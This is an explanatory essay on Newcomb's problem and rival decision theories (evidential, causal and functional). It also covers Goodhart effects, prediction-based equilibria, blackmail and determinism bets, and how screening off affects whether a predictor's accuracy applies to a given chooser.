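# When a predicted choice can stand in for the choice itself

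## What does it mean to let a predicted choice stand in for the choice?

Decision theory is the study of how someone should choose, given what they believe and want. In most textbook cases, nobody has predicted the choice beforehand. For example, a farmer decides when to sow, and the decision has no effect on whether it rains. A smaller group of cases includes a prediction of the choice, and the best known is Newcomb's problem. William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophy in a 1969 essay.

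The problem runs as follows. A person faces two boxes. One is clear and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or she may take both ("two-boxing"). Some time earlier a predictor with an excellent record forecast what she would do. If the predictor foresaw that she would take only the opaque box, the predictor put the $1,000,000 inside; otherwise the predictor left it empty. The predictor has since gone away, and the person knows all of this. ("Predictor" covers any person, program or statistical rule that forecasts what the decision maker will choose.)

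| | The predictor foresaw one box | The predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays exactly $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. Martin Gardner's 1974 column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* printed Nozick's own restatement of the puzzle, which arranges the same four sums in a second table whose columns are "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is incorrect". Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 if the predictor was right and $1,001,000 if not, while taking only the opaque box pays $1,000,000 if the predictor was right and nothing if not. In this table, neither choice pays more in both columns. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in to resolve the puzzle, 89 would have taken one box and 37 both, and most of the rest thought the conditions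 were impossible or inconsistent.

Nozick asked for "enormous confidence" in the predictor's accuracy but gave no figure. He suggested imagining a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains before predicting. He also specified that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor expects the person to decide by a coin toss or some other random event. Later writers usually give a number. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), for example, uses 99%.

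Discussions of this case easily confuse the choice, the prediction and the decision procedure. The choice is an event, which happens when a person takes one box or two. The prediction is an earlier event, in the predictor's head, notes or computer, and it alone determined where the million went. The decision procedure is a rule, not an event. It is whatever rule turns a person's beliefs and wants into an act. The person carries it out when she chooses, and the predictor may have already carried out the same procedure, or something close to it, to find out what she would do.

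Yudkowsky and Soares compare a choice and its prediction to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone keys 6288 + 1048 into each, and each shows 7336. Neither display causes the other. They agree because both machines compute the same sum, and a fault that made one of them show something else would not change that sum. One display corresponds to the choice, the other to the prediction, and the sum to the decision procedure.

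The comparison fits only some predictors, though. A predictor could be right 99% of the time by reconstructing how the person reasons, or by noticing some outward sign that usually goes along with one-boxing. Nozick's visitor measures brain states, and the story leaves open whether the measurements model the person's reasoning or just detect a symptom of it. So "she was predictable" can mean that the prediction and the choice tend to match, or it can make the much stronger claim that both come from the same procedure.

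### Three ways of valuing an option

Three views about rational choice differ in which of these things they treat as open when someone weighs an option. Each starts from expected utility, the average value of an act's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. All three also need those probabilities to vary with the act in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He forgets that studying makes passing more likely. The three views disagree about which sense of "more likely" should count.

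In the formulas below, *a* is an act, *s* is a state of the world that the act does not cause (here, whether the opaque box is full), *u(a, s)* is how good the result is, and the sum runs over all states. Dollars stand in for utility.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. It uses ordinary conditional probability:

EDT value of *a* = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × *u(a, s)*

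P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of the state on learning that the act takes place. With a 99% predictor, learning that the person one-boxes makes it 99% likely that the box is full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Learning that she two-boxes makes a full box 1% likely, which gives 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. (The formula needs each act to have a probability above zero, since nobody can condition on something they are certain will not happen.)

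Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. One small change to the formula is enough:

CDT value of *a* = Σ P(*s*) × *u(a, s)*

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) sets the two formulas side by side, and they differ only in that the evidential formula uses P(*s* | *a*) where the causal one uses P(*s*). Under the causal formula, if *p* is the person's probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p* and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. The philosopher David Lewis gave a formula of the same form in 1981, but his states are full hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. His version handles the student's case because "studying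 would get me through" is one such hypothesis.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the newest of the three. It is the view that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever anything computes it, including inside a predictor. In the same notation, with *F* for the output of the person's procedure:

FDT value of *a* = Σ P(*s* | do(*F* = *a*)) × *u(a, s)*

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each thing to whatever depends on it. The operation sets one item in the diagram to a chosen value, recomputes everything downstream, and leaves the rest alone. In CDT, that item is the physical act. The contents of the box are not downstream of the act, so their probability doesn't change. In FDT, the item is the procedure's output, and if the predictor has modelled the procedure, both the act and the prediction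 are downstream of that output.

| View | Chance of a full box if she takes one | Chance of a full box if she takes both | Value of one box | Value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 99% | 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | *p* | *p* | $1,000,000 × *p* | $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 |
| FDT | 99% | 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

EDT and FDT give the same numbers here, but they can differ when there is no predictor. Everitt and colleagues describe a world in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also gives them unpleasant symptoms. An agent who is handed a kitten would enjoy petting it, but doing so would be evidence of having the parasite. That evidence counts against petting under the EDT formula but not under the CDT formula, because petting does not cause the infection. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an older puzzle with the same structure, in which a lesion causes both a love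 of smoking and cancer. FDT agrees with CDT in that case because a lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so its presence does not depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure.

FDT has a gap that CDT either lacks or has to a lesser degree. Pearl worked out how to infer a causal diagram from observation and experiment, but nobody had done the same for diagrams that include the outputs of procedures. Yudkowsky and Soares called this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They assume that the agent already has the right diagram.

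The last definition is that of a policy, a rule that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. In Newcomb's problem the person sees nothing informative before choosing, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act. If the predictor announced the prediction first, there would still be two acts but four policies: take one box whatever the announcement, take both whatever the announcement, do as predicted, or do the opposite. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version of FDT ranks policies rather than acts.

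Newcomb's problem matters outside its odd setup because the predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. Many of the letter writers in Gardner's column worked out that, with stakes this lopsided, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff on the conditional probabilities once the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues make the same point with spouses who predict each other's faithfulness and employers who predict whether a new hire will prove trustworthy. Each case needs a fact that the act gives evidence about but does not cause.

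### Goodhart effects

The other idea comes from economics. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People often shorten this to the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more exactly, as the collapse of a statistical link between a proxy and what it stood for once someone optimises by relying on the proxy. The paper sorts these effects by what breaks the link.

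The regressional kind comes from noise. When a proxy equals the thing wanted plus some random error, picking the highest scores selects partly for the thing wanted and partly for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone. He will do better than if he picked at random, but his players' ability will be less exceptional than their height. Every inexact proxy has this problem, although the damage may be slight.

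Extremal effects arise when selection reaches cases where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read accurately in ordinary weather but too low in winds stronger than it can handle. Anyone who learned on mild days how much damage goes with each reading will underestimate the damage in a hurricane, and they couldn't have discovered the problem from mild-day readings.

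The causal kind needs an intervention. Umbrellas and rain go together reliably enough that a person looking out of a window can infer the weather from the umbrellas in the street. But carrying an umbrella to make it rain would not work, as Demski and Garrabrant note, because umbrellas don't cause rain.

Adversarial effects require a second agent with its own aims. In the standard example, the British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a bounty on dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the episode as supposed, but it illustrates the effect whether or not it happened.

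### Why a prediction is a proxy

A prediction is available now and stands in for something available only later, and people consult it only because such predictions have matched in the past. Newcomb's predictor cannot wait to see which box the person takes, so it pays out on the forecast instead. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition fits this case a little loosely, because their proxies stand for goals, while a prediction stands for a fact about what somebody will do. But the worry still applies, because the match between predictions and choices is a statistical regularity and someone may start to rely on it.

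Some of the people who wrote to *Scientific American* said that if the predictor was going to act after they had begun thinking about the problem, they would do their best to settle on one box so that the predictor would put in the million. A few added that they hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. If this had worked, predictions of one-boxing would have been wrong for exactly the people who relied on them. Nozick commented that these readers gave the predictor too little credit. A good predictor also foresees the last-minute switch, so its prediction still matches their choice and they get only $1,000. Whether prediction and choice still match depends on how the predictor made the prediction, which cannot be learned from a 99% accuracy rate alone.

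The substitution can also run the other way. Someone who takes only the opaque box so that it will already have been filled is using her choice, which she controls, as a proxy for the prediction, which she doesn't. She resembles the person with the umbrella. Defenders of CDT think the resemblance is exact. According to FDT, it fails because the predictor modelled her decision procedure, whereas the clouds didn't model anything. EDT doesn't depend on which view is right, because its formula contains only the conditional probability.

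All of this concerns predictions that someone else makes and the agent does not see. The agent does not react to such a prediction, so to judge it as evidence we ask where its accuracy comes from and whether that source applies to the person now choosing. A forecast that the agent makes of its own act, or reads before acting, is different because it enters into the deliberation whose result it is meant to predict. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and intend to prove it wrong. More surveying would not make that map accurate. If the builders instead followed whatever map they received, every map would be accurate, and the mapmaker would in effect be choosing the route.

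The same prediction can move from one situation to the other. If the person in front of the boxes knows the predictor's method well enough to run it herself, she can work out what the predictor predicted. She then has a prediction of her own choice before she has made it.

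## Once the prediction has been made, may you treat it as fixed?

In the basic version of Newcomb's problem, the person cannot run the predictor and does not know what it predicted. She knows only that the predictor made its prediction yesterday and that the opaque box has been full or empty since then. A follower of CDT treats the contents as settled while comparing the two options. Followers of EDT and FDT do not, for different reasons.

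The argument for treating the contents as settled is that, under the CDT formula, taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead however likely the person thinks it is that the opaque box is full. She doesn't need to work out that probability or find out how good the predictor is. Philosophers call this a dominance argument because one option does better than the other in every possible state of the world, and the choice doesn't affect which state is real.

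In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment gives a related argument that goes back to Nozick. Suppose the chooser has a friend who can see into the opaque box from behind. Whether he sees a million dollars or nothing, he hopes she takes both boxes, so she knows his advice without asking for it. In Kment's version, the friend is the chooser herself with better information. She can be sure that she would take both boxes if she knew what was in the opaque one, and it seems reasonable to defer to someone who shares all her aims and knows more.

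The opposing argument uses the predictor's accuracy, *p*. By the EDT formula, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *p* and taking two is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − *p*) + $1,000, so one box is worth more whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005, the threshold Gardner's correspondents found. If the predictor is right 80% of the time, one box is worth $800,000 and two are worth $201,000.

This threshold assumes that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. If it is right about one-boxers with probability *p*₁ and about two-boxers with probability *p*₂, EDT recommends taking one box when *p*₁ + *p*₂ is more than 1.001. A predictor that always says "both boxes" is right 90% of the time if 90% of people take both. But *p*₁ is then 0 and *p*₂ is 1, so their sum is below 1.001, and EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes.

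A follower of FDT also gives the two options different chances of a full box, but only because she thinks the predictor worked through her own decision procedure. To her, the 99% accuracy only measures how faithfully the predictor did so. If the accuracy came from a trait that merely correlates with one-boxing, she would treat the contents as fixed and take both boxes.

### Causally fixed, counterfactually fixed, and known

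Calling a prediction "fixed" can mean at least three things. It is causally fixed if nothing the person does now will change it. It is counterfactually fixed if it would have been the same had she chosen differently. It may also be fixed in the looser sense that she knows what it was.

A person can know an outcome in advance even though it depends on what she does. Someone about to switch on a lamp, for example, knows that the room will be bright. An event can also be counterfactually fixed before it happens. Kment describes a person who declines to buy lottery ticket 17 and then watches a random draw in which 17 wins. It seems that if he had bought the ticket, 17 would still have won, because his purchase has no causal connection with the draw. But if the company had used a second, identical machine, 17 might not have won.

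Everyone agrees that the prediction in Newcomb's problem is causally fixed and that the person choosing doesn't know it. They disagree about whether it is also counterfactually fixed, as the dominance argument requires, meaning that it would have been the same if she had chosen otherwise. According to *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015), a two-boxer thinks it would have been the same, so even a correct prediction could have turned out wrong, while a one-boxer thinks the predictor would have foreseen the other choice. The paper argues that causal independence doesn't establish counterfactual independence. For example, the results of measurements on two entangled photons depend on each other although neither causes the other. The paper treats both kinds of chooser as rational but starting from opposite assumptions.

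Their definition makes the one-boxer's assumption a little too easy to justify, though. They say that counterfactual dependence amounts to statistical dependence when choices and events are treated as random variables. By that standard, whether a host has the cat parasite would depend counterfactually on whether he pets the kitten. But most people would say that he would have had the parasite even if he hadn't petted the kitten. FDT is an attempt to identify which correlations would still hold if the choice were different.

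### Nash equilibrium and Perfect Prediction Equilibrium

Standard game theory, like the two-boxer, treats the other player's move as fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only his own. Fourny and colleagues compare this with two textbook models of competition between firms. In the Cournot model, each firm decides how much to produce and takes the other firm's output as given. In the Stackelberg model, one firm goes first and allows for how the other will respond. The one-boxer reasons like the Stackelberg firm that goes first, even though the predictor has already moved, because his move was a response to the choice he foresaw her making.

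They build a solution concept on this idea and illustrate its effect with a game. Peter can trust Mary or not. If he doesn't, both get 0. If he does, Mary can either keep her side of the bargain, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and Peter −1.

On the usual analysis, Mary cheats at her turn because cheating gets her 2 and keeping the bargain gets her 1. Peter foresees this and doesn't trust her, so both get 0. In a Perfect Prediction Equilibrium, Mary doesn't assume that Peter would have made the same move whatever she did. She reasons that if she cheated, Peter would have foreseen it and not trusted her, and she would have got 0. So she keeps the bargain, Peter foresees this and trusts her, and both get 1.

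The equilibrium applies to finite games in which the players move in turn, can see every earlier move, and are never indifferent between two outcomes. Fourny and colleagues prove that every such game has exactly one equilibrium of this kind, and that no other outcome would be better for both players. The equilibrium is also a fixed point, meaning a forecast that stays correct after the people it concerns react to it, and players who work it out and act on it bring about the outcome it predicts.

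These results don't show that Mary ought to reason this way, because the proofs assume common knowledge that every player does. Peter loses if he trusts her and she reasons in the ordinary way. Mary's position is also stranger than the chooser's in the usual Newcomb's problem, and is more like that of a chooser who can see inside both boxes. By the time she moves, she can see that Peter trusted her, which conflicts with her thought that he would have foreseen her cheating.

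### "Why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers often answer the dominance argument by pointing to the results. With a 99% accurate predictor, people who take one box leave far richer on average than people who take both, which is odd if two-boxing is the rational choice.

Two-boxers reply that the predictor gave the two groups different choices. Nearly all the one-boxers were choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and they gave up $1,000. Nearly all the two-boxers were choosing between nothing and $1,000, and they took the $1,000. If an eccentric gave a million dollars to everyone who believed that seven is an even number, the believers would be rich but still wrong. On this view, a fair test compares people whose boxes had the same contents. But the two sides disagree about whether to hold the contents constant, so neither way of counting settles the question.

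Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* includes an objection he first raised as a referee of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. A blackmailer offers to keep quiet about a secret that would ruin the victim, in exchange for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. The victim is certain that she will never face anything similar again, so refusing can't deter anyone. According to functional decision theory (FDT), she should refuse, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed by someone like this. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because she is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

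Once a threat has arrived, people who pay do far better than people who refuse, but those who refuse may do better over a lifetime because they receive fewer threats. Schwarz accepts that it makes sense for an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build to compare lifetime outcomes, but he points out that FDT isn't guaranteed to win that comparison. Somebody might punish followers of FDT by offering them only bad choices. The engineer could also build an agent who follows CDT and is too proud to give in to threats, which would deter blackmailers just as well. He concedes that the case proves little, since neither side can establish its verdict from premises that the other accepts.

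Whether FDT recommends refusing depends on how reliable the blackmailer is. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and that the blackmailer threatens only the people he expects to pay. If he is wrong 1% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $10,000 on average and a policy of paying costs 99 cents, so a follower of FDT pays, like everyone else. Refusing is better only when his error rate is below about one in a million. The verdict that Schwarz finds insane therefore applies only to a threat that people who refuse would almost never receive. That makes the verdict easier to accept, but it doesn't help the rare person who does receive the threat.

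Defenders of FDT answer more directly, by denying that refusing throws away a sure thing. Either the blackmailer predicted correctly or he didn't, they say, and everyone agrees about what to do if he didn't. If he did, he never threatened anyone who would refuse. This splits the problem as Nozick's second table did, into "correct" and "incorrect" columns. A follower of CDT has no reason to accept the split, because her act helps to decide which column she is in. Once the threat has arrived, refusing makes the prediction wrong. So the answer works only for someone who already agrees that the prediction isn't counterfactually fixed.

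Another of his cases has no predictor. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. If FDT's output for this choice were "no children", his father would probably not have had him, so according to FDT he should have children. People in his position who follow CDT have happier lives. A defender of FDT can reply that, of the two outcomes his decision procedure controls, the man gets the one he prefers. But the other outcome is that he never existed, and it is hard to see how someone already deliberating could treat that as still possible.

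Schwarz has a technical objection to the supposition at the centre of FDT. The person has to ask what would happen if her procedure returned "two boxes" when in fact it returns "one box". Since the procedure is a mathematical function, she is supposing a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so it would follow both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million. It is also unclear whether her probabilities would still obey the laws of probability after such a supposition. Schwarz suggests that she instead suppose she is the kind of agent who takes two boxes, which is possible.

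Topper's *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives a reason to think that everyone has this problem. Suppose that a good decision procedure *f*, given a situation *x*, always returns *b*. To find out that *b* is best, *f* has to compare it with some other option *c* by working out what would happen if *f*(*x*) were *c*. Since *f* is deterministic, *f*(*x*) can't be *c*, but *f* can't weigh its options without considering that case. Topper thinks the three theories differ in how much else they change in the imagined world, with EDT changing the most, CDT the least, and FDT an amount in between.

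This answer seems incomplete. A follower of FDT has to suppose something false about the mathematics, and nobody has given a general method for doing that. A follower of CDT doesn't need to suppose this, because she can imagine her hand moving differently without any change to the procedure, much as a fault might change one calculator's display.

### Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

CDT has serious trouble of its own when the agent thinks that the past and the laws of nature determine what she will do. Arif Ahmed devised the best-known cases. In one, as Kment restates it, a person must either raise her arm or keep it down, and either act places a bet on *P*. *P* is the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together guarantee that she keeps her arm down. She is sure that determinism is true and that she can't affect the past or the laws.

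| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| She raises her arm | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| She keeps it down | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Raising her arm pays $9 more in each column, so a follower of CDT raises it whatever probability she gives to *P*. But if she raises it, the past didn't determine that she would keep it down, so *P* is false and she loses $1. If she keeps it down, *P* is true and she wins $1. Raising her arm therefore amounts to betting that she won't raise it. She can tell herself that, given the actual past, she would have lost $10 by keeping it down. But nobody in her position could have kept it down given that past and those laws.

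Ahmed's other case is a bet on the laws themselves. Someone confident in a deterministic theory *L* must assert either *L* or its denial, and wins a prize for asserting the truth. Causal decision theorists usually imagine a different choice by keeping the past as it was and allowing a tiny breach of the laws just before the act. Suppose *L* would be true if she asserted it. Then *L* and the past together determine that she asserts *L*. If she asserted the denial instead, with the same past, *L* would have to be false, so the denial would be true. Asserting the denial is therefore never the worse bet, however confident she is in *L*. Kment constructs a similar bet that defeats the alternative of keeping the laws and letting the past vary.

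Kment argues that CDT is right to hold fixed whatever the decision doesn't affect, but wrong to weigh options in situations where those fixed facts rule them out. He proposes that the person evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with the unaffected facts. In the first bet, if determinism is true and raising her arm is compatible with the past and the laws, then the past and the laws determine that she raises it. *P* is therefore false, and she can see that raising her arm loses the bet.

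In Newcomb's problem, this means the agent should use the EDT formula and take one box if she is certain that facts beyond her influence determine her choice. If she is certain that they don't, she should use the CDT formula and take both. If she is unsure, she should average the two formulas, with weights that depend on how likely she thinks each case is, given that the option she is evaluating is possible.

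Kment considers the objection that this gives far too much weight to a tiny difference. Suppose a predictor is 99% accurate and a person thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty. If she is sure that the past gives one of her options a 99.99% chance but doesn't settle which she will take, one box is worth $500,000 and two are worth $501,000. If she is sure that the past settles her choice completely, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the values change because her evidence really does change. When both options are possible, the fact that one-boxing is possible gives her no evidence about the prediction. But if only one option is possible, she will take it, so the fact that it is possible is strong evidence about what was predicted.

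In practice, his proposal favours one-boxing much more than the word "average" suggests. With the same numbers, if she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, whether or not determinism holds, his formula favours one-boxing once she gives determinism a probability above about 0.2%, so she would take both only if she were almost certain that her choices are undetermined.

Adam Elga turned Ahmed's cases into a general proof against CDT. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) sets out the proof and answers it. The proof uses two separate decisions about whether to raise a hand. The person deciding is very confident that a deterministic theory, *D*, is true. In the first decision, she wins a prize for raising her hand if *D* is true, or the same prize for keeping it down if *D* is false. In the second, she gets a million dollars if a proposition *H* is true, whatever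 she does, and an extra $1,000 if she keeps her hand down. *H* is the proposition that the universe began in a state from which *D* would lead to her raising her hand.

It seems obvious that she should raise her hand in the first decision, since she believes *D*. The second is a Newcomb problem, so a follower of CDT keeps her hand down. Elga shows that no single set of probabilities supports both. Write P₁ for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P₂ for those on the supposition that she doesn't. Then

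P₁(*D*) ≤ P₁(*H*) ≤ P₂(*H*) ≤ P₂(not *D*)

The first step holds because if she raises her hand and *D* is true, *H* is also true. The middle step is required for preferring the extra money no matter how small it is compared with the million. The last step holds because if *H* is true and she keeps her hand down, *D* must be false. But raising her hand in the first decision requires P₁(*D*) to be greater than P₂(not *D*), which contradicts the chain.

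Fusco accepts the proof but denies that it refutes CDT. The two decisions offer different prizes, and learning what the prizes are can change how likely the person thinks she is to choose each option. That changes what she thinks a good predictor predicted, and a deterministic law is in effect a very good predictor. So she may start both decisions with the same probabilities but act on different ones.

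In one of her examples, a woman who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, can take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he foresaw her staying, or $15 in Secaucus if he foresaw her going. If she is 75% sure that he foresaw her staying, then staying is worth $7.50 to her and going is worth $3.75. On one standard version of CDT, she stays, and as she settles on staying she becomes surer that the money is there. In a second problem, a different predictor has put $20 in her bank account if he foresaw her staying, and she is certain to get $5 if she goes to Secaucus. Starting with the same probabilities, she now takes the bus, and on the way she becomes surer that he foresaw her going. The same person can make both choices, even though no single set of probabilities at the moment of acting would support both.

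If a person faces Elga's two decisions at the same time, her total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each. The combined problem is a Newcomb problem only if the extra $1,000 is worth more than the prize for betting on *D*. Otherwise neither act does better in every state, and CDT doesn't commit her to keeping her hand down.

This seems a good answer to Elga's proof, provided that someone can have probabilities for her own options while she is still deciding, which some philosophers deny. It doesn't help with Ahmed's bet on the past. In that case, raising her arm is worth $9 more than not raising it, whatever the probability of *P*, so shifts in her probabilities make no difference. A follower of CDT still raises her arm, knowing that she will lose a dollar.

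### Does a predicted person decide at all?

Another response to all these cases is that they contain no decision. The decision theorist James Joyce has defended CDT along these lines. As Kment reports his view, if a deterministic law and the past leave the person only one option, she isn't really choosing, so she should consider only the possibility that the law is false. If the law is false, both options are open and the dominance argument goes through.

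Kment replies with another bet. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it costs $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. Someone who is nearly certain of determinism, but ignores the possibility that it is true because she would then have no choice, will bet against it, risking $1,000,000 to win $1. Fusco is more sympathetic to Joyce. On her account, even if one of the options is impossible, the person can still choose which option she justifiably believes is the impossible one.

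An online exchange that began in November 2025 discussed the same question without the physics. One side argued that an act isn't free if someone can predict it better than chance, however hard the person acting tries to prevent that. On this view, a free person should take both boxes, while someone who isn't free has nothing to decide and can only hope that she turns out to be a one-boxer. So anyone who is unsure whether she is free should take both. This argument has the same structure as Joyce's and the same weakness, because it gives no weight to the case in which most of the money is at stake.

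The other side compared the person to a calculation. The sum 71 + 12 has the answer 83 before anyone presses a key, and that answer still comes from the sum. In the same way, a predictor can know how someone's deliberation will end even though the outcome comes only from her deliberation. The first side objected that nobody would ask whether a calculator *should* show 83 or 84.

Unlike a calculator's output, what a person does depends on her reasons. If the clear box held $2,000,000 instead of $1,000, a typical one-boxer would take both boxes, and a good predictor would have foreseen that too. She can't outwit the predictor, but she still benefits from thinking about which option is better. The first side also objected that a person already facing the boxes can't go back and become a one-boxer before the prediction. She doesn't need to if the predictor examined the same procedure she is using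 now, but the objection stands if it examined something else about her.

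## When does a predictor's good record stop applying to you?

A predictor can be right nine times out of ten without knowing anything about how people reason. Suppose half of a population has some trait T, such as a gene. 90% of people with T take only the opaque box, compared with 10% of people without it. The predictor tests each person only for T, then fills the opaque box if they have it and leaves it empty if they don't. Out of every 100 people, it correctly predicts 45 one-boxers with T and 45 two-boxers without it, so its accuracy is 90%.

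A player who doesn't know whether he has T can use these figures in the EDT formula. Of the 50 people who take one box, 45 have T, so one-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Of the 50 who take both, five have T, so two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) uses the same probabilities to show how far EDT and CDT can disagree.

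Now suppose that a laboratory tells the player his test result. If he has T, the opaque box is full, and he is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. If he lacks T, the box is empty, and he is choosing between nothing and $1,000. He gains $1,000 by taking both boxes in either case, and EDT now agrees with CDT. His test result screens off his act from the prediction, which means that once he knows the result, his act carries no further evidence about what the predictor predicted:

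P(full | T, one box) = P(full | T, both boxes) = 1

If the laboratory tells everyone their results and everyone reasons this way, all 100 people take both boxes. The predictor still predicts that the 50 with T will take one, so its accuracy falls to 50%. If only half the population gets the results, its overall accuracy is 70%, but that figure isn't a good guide for anyone, because the predictor's accuracy is 90% for people who don't know their results and 50% for those who do. A player should ask how accurate the predictor has been for people who knew what he knows.

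He also needs to be very sure of his result. Suppose he is 99% sure that he has T, and that people with the same evidence still choose in the old 90-to-10 pattern. The chance of a full box is then 99.9% if he takes one box and 91.7% if he takes both, so EDT still favours taking one box, by about $81,000. With these stakes, he has to be about 99.99% sure before EDT recommends taking both, because even a weak remaining correlation between his choice and the million dollars outweighs a certain thousand.

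### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

A well-known dispute about screening off concerns the smoking lesion, a puzzle in which smoking is only a symptom of whatever causes cancer. Schwarz (2021), in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, describes a version with a gene in place of the lesion and a woman who slightly prefers to smoke but strongly prefers not to get cancer. As with the kitten and the parasite, EDT seems to imply that she should abstain. Almost everyone thinks this is bad advice, since abstaining wouldn't protect her.

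According to the "tickle defence" of EDT, the gene presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving, and she can tell whether she has one. From that she can already judge whether she is likely to have the gene, so lighting a cigarette would give her no further evidence. As with the laboratory's test result, EDT then permits her to smoke.

The philosopher Ellery Eells generalised this defence in the early 1980s. He argued that a common cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If she knows what she believes and wants, she doesn't need a special sensation, because given that knowledge, her act gives her no further evidence of the common cause. Huttegger and others call this knowledge a "metatickle".

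Bas van Fraassen objected that the gene might also affect whether an intention to smoke results in smoking. A woman who knew all her desires could then still learn something about whether she has the gene from seeing herself smoke. Arif Ahmed, whose book Schwarz is discussing, replies that her real options are to try to smoke or not to try. Trying isn't evidence of the gene, so under EDT she should try.

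Schwarz is more worried about the assumption that people know their own desires. Under decision theory, an agent should choose whatever has the highest expected utility given her actual beliefs and desires. She could do this reliably without being able to say what they are. He describes a gene that causes a desire to smoke so strong that its carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. The woman in his example doesn't have the gene, but she doesn't know that, and she doesn't know how strong her own desire is. Every carrier smokes, so not smoking would be excellent news, and under EDT she should not smoke.

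Ahmed suggests that someone deciding whether to smoke would learn about her desires as she deliberates, because she would notice herself growing confident that she will smoke. Schwarz answers that this information comes too late. While she is undecided, smoking is still bad news. Once she is certain that she will smoke, not smoking has a probability of zero and therefore no EDT value.

Schwarz isn't fully convinced that his own case is coherent, because it's hard to imagine someone who explicitly weighs smoking against cancer but doesn't know whether she would accept cancer for the sake of smoking. But the objection doesn't depend on such an extreme case. The calculation for the player who is 99% sure suggests that ordinary, slightly unreliable self-knowledge may leave enough correlation to change EDT's advice when one outcome matters far more than the other.

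The philosopher Brian Skyrms found a further difficulty when he modelled the deliberation step by step. In his model of Newcomb's problem, a follower of EDT becomes more confident that she will choose whichever option currently looks better. As she becomes surer of her choice, she learns more about her inclinations, so the difference shrinks between the probability of a full box given that she takes one box and the probability given that she takes both. If she starts undecided, the difference is large, one-boxing looks better, and she moves towards it. With the usual stakes, the two options tie when the difference is 0.001. If she became any surer, two-boxing would look better and she would move back. So she gets stuck, almost certain that she will take one box. Only someone who starts nearly certain of taking both ends up taking both, so EDT and CDT still disagree.

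Huttegger changes one assumption, so that the difference shrinks because she learns about herself, even if she remains undecided. Once the difference has gone, it doesn't come back. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 more, and she moves towards it. He claims only a limited agreement between the two theories, since they still conflict when someone expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her decisions, as van Fraassen's smoker might. His model also assumes that self-knowledge removes the correlation, which is plausible for a gene that works through cravings but less plausible for some predictors.

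### When no earlier fact screens off the choice

Suppose the predictor works through the player's own reasoning, as in FDT's version of the story. The player may know her beliefs, her desires and the rule she uses to decide, but these are only the inputs to that reasoning. Similarly, someone can know that two calculators both received 6288 + 1048 without knowing what they show. Only the conclusion of her reasoning would screen off her act, and by the time she knows that conclusion, she has decided.

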